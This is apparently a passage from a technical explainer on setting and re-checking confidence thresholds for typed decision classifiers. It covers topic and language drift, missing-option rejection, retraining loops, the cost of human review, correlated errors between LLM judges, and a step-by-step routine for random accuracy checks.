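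A change of subject can be just as disruptive. Brom also tested news headlines, financial tweets, political claims and Portuguese fake news (registered). Jev's expected calibration error was 0.020 on the Portuguese assistant requests but ranged from 0.076 to 0.171 on these other subjects. Laya needed 250 labelled examples to come within two percentage points of Jev's accuracy on the tweets and on fake news, and 8,000 on headlines. On political claims, no number tested was enough. With thresholds chosen on each subject's own cases, the promise held in 39 of 40 tests for Learn then Test, 35 for the Beta rule and 20 for the point rule.

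A test set from the same source as the training data may not show what a classifier has learned. After further training, Laya classified about 98% of the Portuguese news items correctly, but removing the punctuation lowered its accuracy by 34 percentage points. Laya had learned to rely on quotation and exclamation marks, which were more common in the fake items. On the assistant requests, the further-trained version chose the right intent 42% of the time when it received no text, because it had learned which intents were common.

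### Missing options

If the caller of a typed decision model leaves out the right option, any accepted answer is wrong. One safeguard is to add an option such as "none of these" and reject the case if that option's probability exceeds a threshold. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tested whether such thresholds carry over from one task to another. It set each threshold using 80 pairs of option lists, one list with the right answer and one without, with a target of rejecting at most 5% of cases where the right answer was present.

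For both Jev and Laya, six of 12 transfers exceeded that limit. A Jev threshold of 0.06, chosen on encyclopedia entries and applied to naming emotions in texts, rejected 92.2% of texts for which the right emotion was missing from the options, but also 69.3% of texts for which it was available. The threshold chosen on emotions was 1.00, which no probability can exceed, so it rejected nothing on every other task.

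The models also behaved differently with longer lists of options when they could choose "none of these" directly. As the list grew from two intents to ten, the share of requests matching no supported intent that Laya caught rose from 83% to 99%, but the share of answerable requests it wrongly rejected rose from 15.2% to 48.8%. Jev wrongly rejected about 3% of answerable requests at both lengths, but its detection of unsupported requests fell from 84% to 75%. The longer lists also contained different intents and made more requests answerable, so their length may not be the only cause.

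### Changes over time

Brom's drift experiment was his only confirmatory test of thresholds in use. It used streams of 9,000 requests in which, partway through, new topics appeared, the language switched from Portuguese to English, or two pairs of intents swapped labels. The promised accuracy was 95%, a wrong action cost 10 and a review cost 1. People labelled the rejected requests and a random 5% of the accepted ones.

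The preregistered question was whether an automatic retraining loop would help. The loop retrained the classifier when the random checks gave strong evidence of low accuracy, and then chose a new threshold with the Beta rule. To count as useful, it had to cost less than retraining every 3,000 requests for at least two of the three changes. It failed this test because it cost more for the new topics and the swapped labels. It cost less only for the change of language, which had hardly affected accuracy. The table shows the average cost per request and the share of 500-request periods after the change in which accuracy was below 95%.

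| Method | New topics: cost | Periods below 95% | Swapped labels: cost | Periods below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 0.920 | 94% | 0.883 | 96% |
| Retraining loop | 0.764 | 86% | 0.825 | 93% |
| Retraining every 3,000 requests | 0.720 | 83% | 0.806 | 62% |
| Recalibration only | 0.742 | 57% | 0.781 | 38% |
| New threshold every 500 requests, by Learn then Test | 0.668 | 37% | 0.773 | 21% |

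The loop reacted late because people checked only about 25 accepted requests in each period. If accuracy among accepted requests falls from 99% to 95%, 25 checks still have a 28% chance of finding no error. With the new topics, the first retraining typically came 1,924 requests after the change.

Choosing a new threshold in every period worked best, although this comparison is exploratory. People had to label 302 of every 1,000 requests after new topics appeared and 572 after the labels were swapped, compared with 110 and 133 for the loop. Still, more than a third of the periods with new topics were below 95%. After a change that large, someone has to decide whether to let the classifier keep acting.

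In a registered follow-up, recalibration worked better when it gave less weight to old labels. Reducing their weight by 20% each period instead of 10% cut the share of periods below the promised level from 57% to 26% with new topics, and from 38% to 22% with swapped labels. When typing noise rose and fell in a regular cycle, choosing a new threshold every period left 1% of periods below that level, compared with 51% for recalibration alone.

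In another registered test, Jev predicted whether the next value in a monthly statistical series would be higher than the last. It was right 54.0% of the time, compared with 52.2% for always answering "higher" and 67.3% for standard forecasting software. Even with the software's forecasts, thresholds based on several past months combined missed a 70% accuracy target in 33% to 50% of later months. Tracking each confidence range separately never missed the target, but left fewer than half as many cases to act on.

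### What to do with rejected cases

A threshold saves money only if someone can handle the rejected cases at a reasonable cost. Singh and colleagues calculate the break-even cost per review by dividing the error costs that abstention prevents, averaged over all cases, by the share of cases sent to review. If reviewing 20% of cases lowers error costs from 0.50 to 0.30 per case, review saves money as long as it costs less than 0.20/0.20, or 1, per reviewed case. The reviewers' own mistakes reduce the savings.

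Sending rejected cases to a second model is cheaper, but it corrects the original model's errors only where the second model is right. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two typed decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three low-cost language models. The models judged texts against written criteria, and the researchers compared their verdicts with human ratings on 5,003 items from nine sets.

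Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven sets with graded ratings against the language models' answers. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. The expected share would have been about 50% if their errors had been independent of Jev's. For Decider, the observed share was 86.5% and the expected share was 48%. Across all of Jev's errors on these sets, the language models repeated errors most often in the highest range of Jev's confidence, where they repeated 81% to 93% of them, depending on the set.

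A second model is therefore a weak check on confident predictions. In a cascade, the second model receives only the uncertain cases, so it can't catch confident errors. With Jev first, the best cascade in the main test was only 2.0 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, even with a threshold chosen in hindsight. But cascades matched the best language model for less than half its cost on seven of the nine sets. People also disagreed about many of these items, including 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several human ratings. A second model might repeat fewer of the first model's errors on questions with clear answers.

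Combining models that make different errors can improve accuracy. On the political claims, Jev was right in 50% of its 100 most confident answers and the further-trained Laya in 60%, while averaging their probabilities gave 67% in an exploratory analysis. Before paying for a second model, a company can run it on the confident errors found in earlier random checks and count how many it gets right.

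Adding models won't help if the input doesn't contain the answer. One option is to ask a question with fewer possible answers. On the political claims, with six possible ratings, no rule could guarantee even 90% accuracy. When Brom asked only whether a claim was on the true or the false side, 95% to 97% of the 100 most confident answers were right. Another option is to ask the customer for more information, but a company should test whether it helps, because adding the speaker's record did not measurably improve the ratings of the political claims.

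### A routine for re-checking

The following routine assumes a promise of 99% accuracy among accepted cases:

1. Record the model version, the wording of the question and options, the probabilities and the threshold for every decision. Between 29 September and 20 October 2026, TypeSafe's documentation changed to include a new version of Jev, so a threshold without a version number may refer to a different model.
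2. Keep a fixed set of labelled cases and run it again after every change of version or wording. This shows whether the model has changed, but not whether customers' messages have.
3. Each week, choose accepted cases at random in each language or customer group. Have people label them without seeing the prediction.
4. Keep these labels separate from those of rejected cases, which are harder and would make the accepted error rate look too high.
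5. Send all cases in a group to review if four or more of 100 random checks find an error. At a true accuracy of 99%, this happens by chance less than 2% of the time.
6. Each month, calculate the lower bound from recent random checks. If it is below 99%, raise the threshold and test again on fresh cases, or collect more labels while people review the group. Before lowering the threshold, label a random sample of all incoming cases and repeat Learn then Test from the highest candidate down.
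7. Divide the permitted risk among the checks. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% chance of passing an inadequate threshold, have up to a 46% chance of passing at least one in a year. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, each test can have a risk of only about 0.4%, which requires 546 accepted cases without an error instead of 299.
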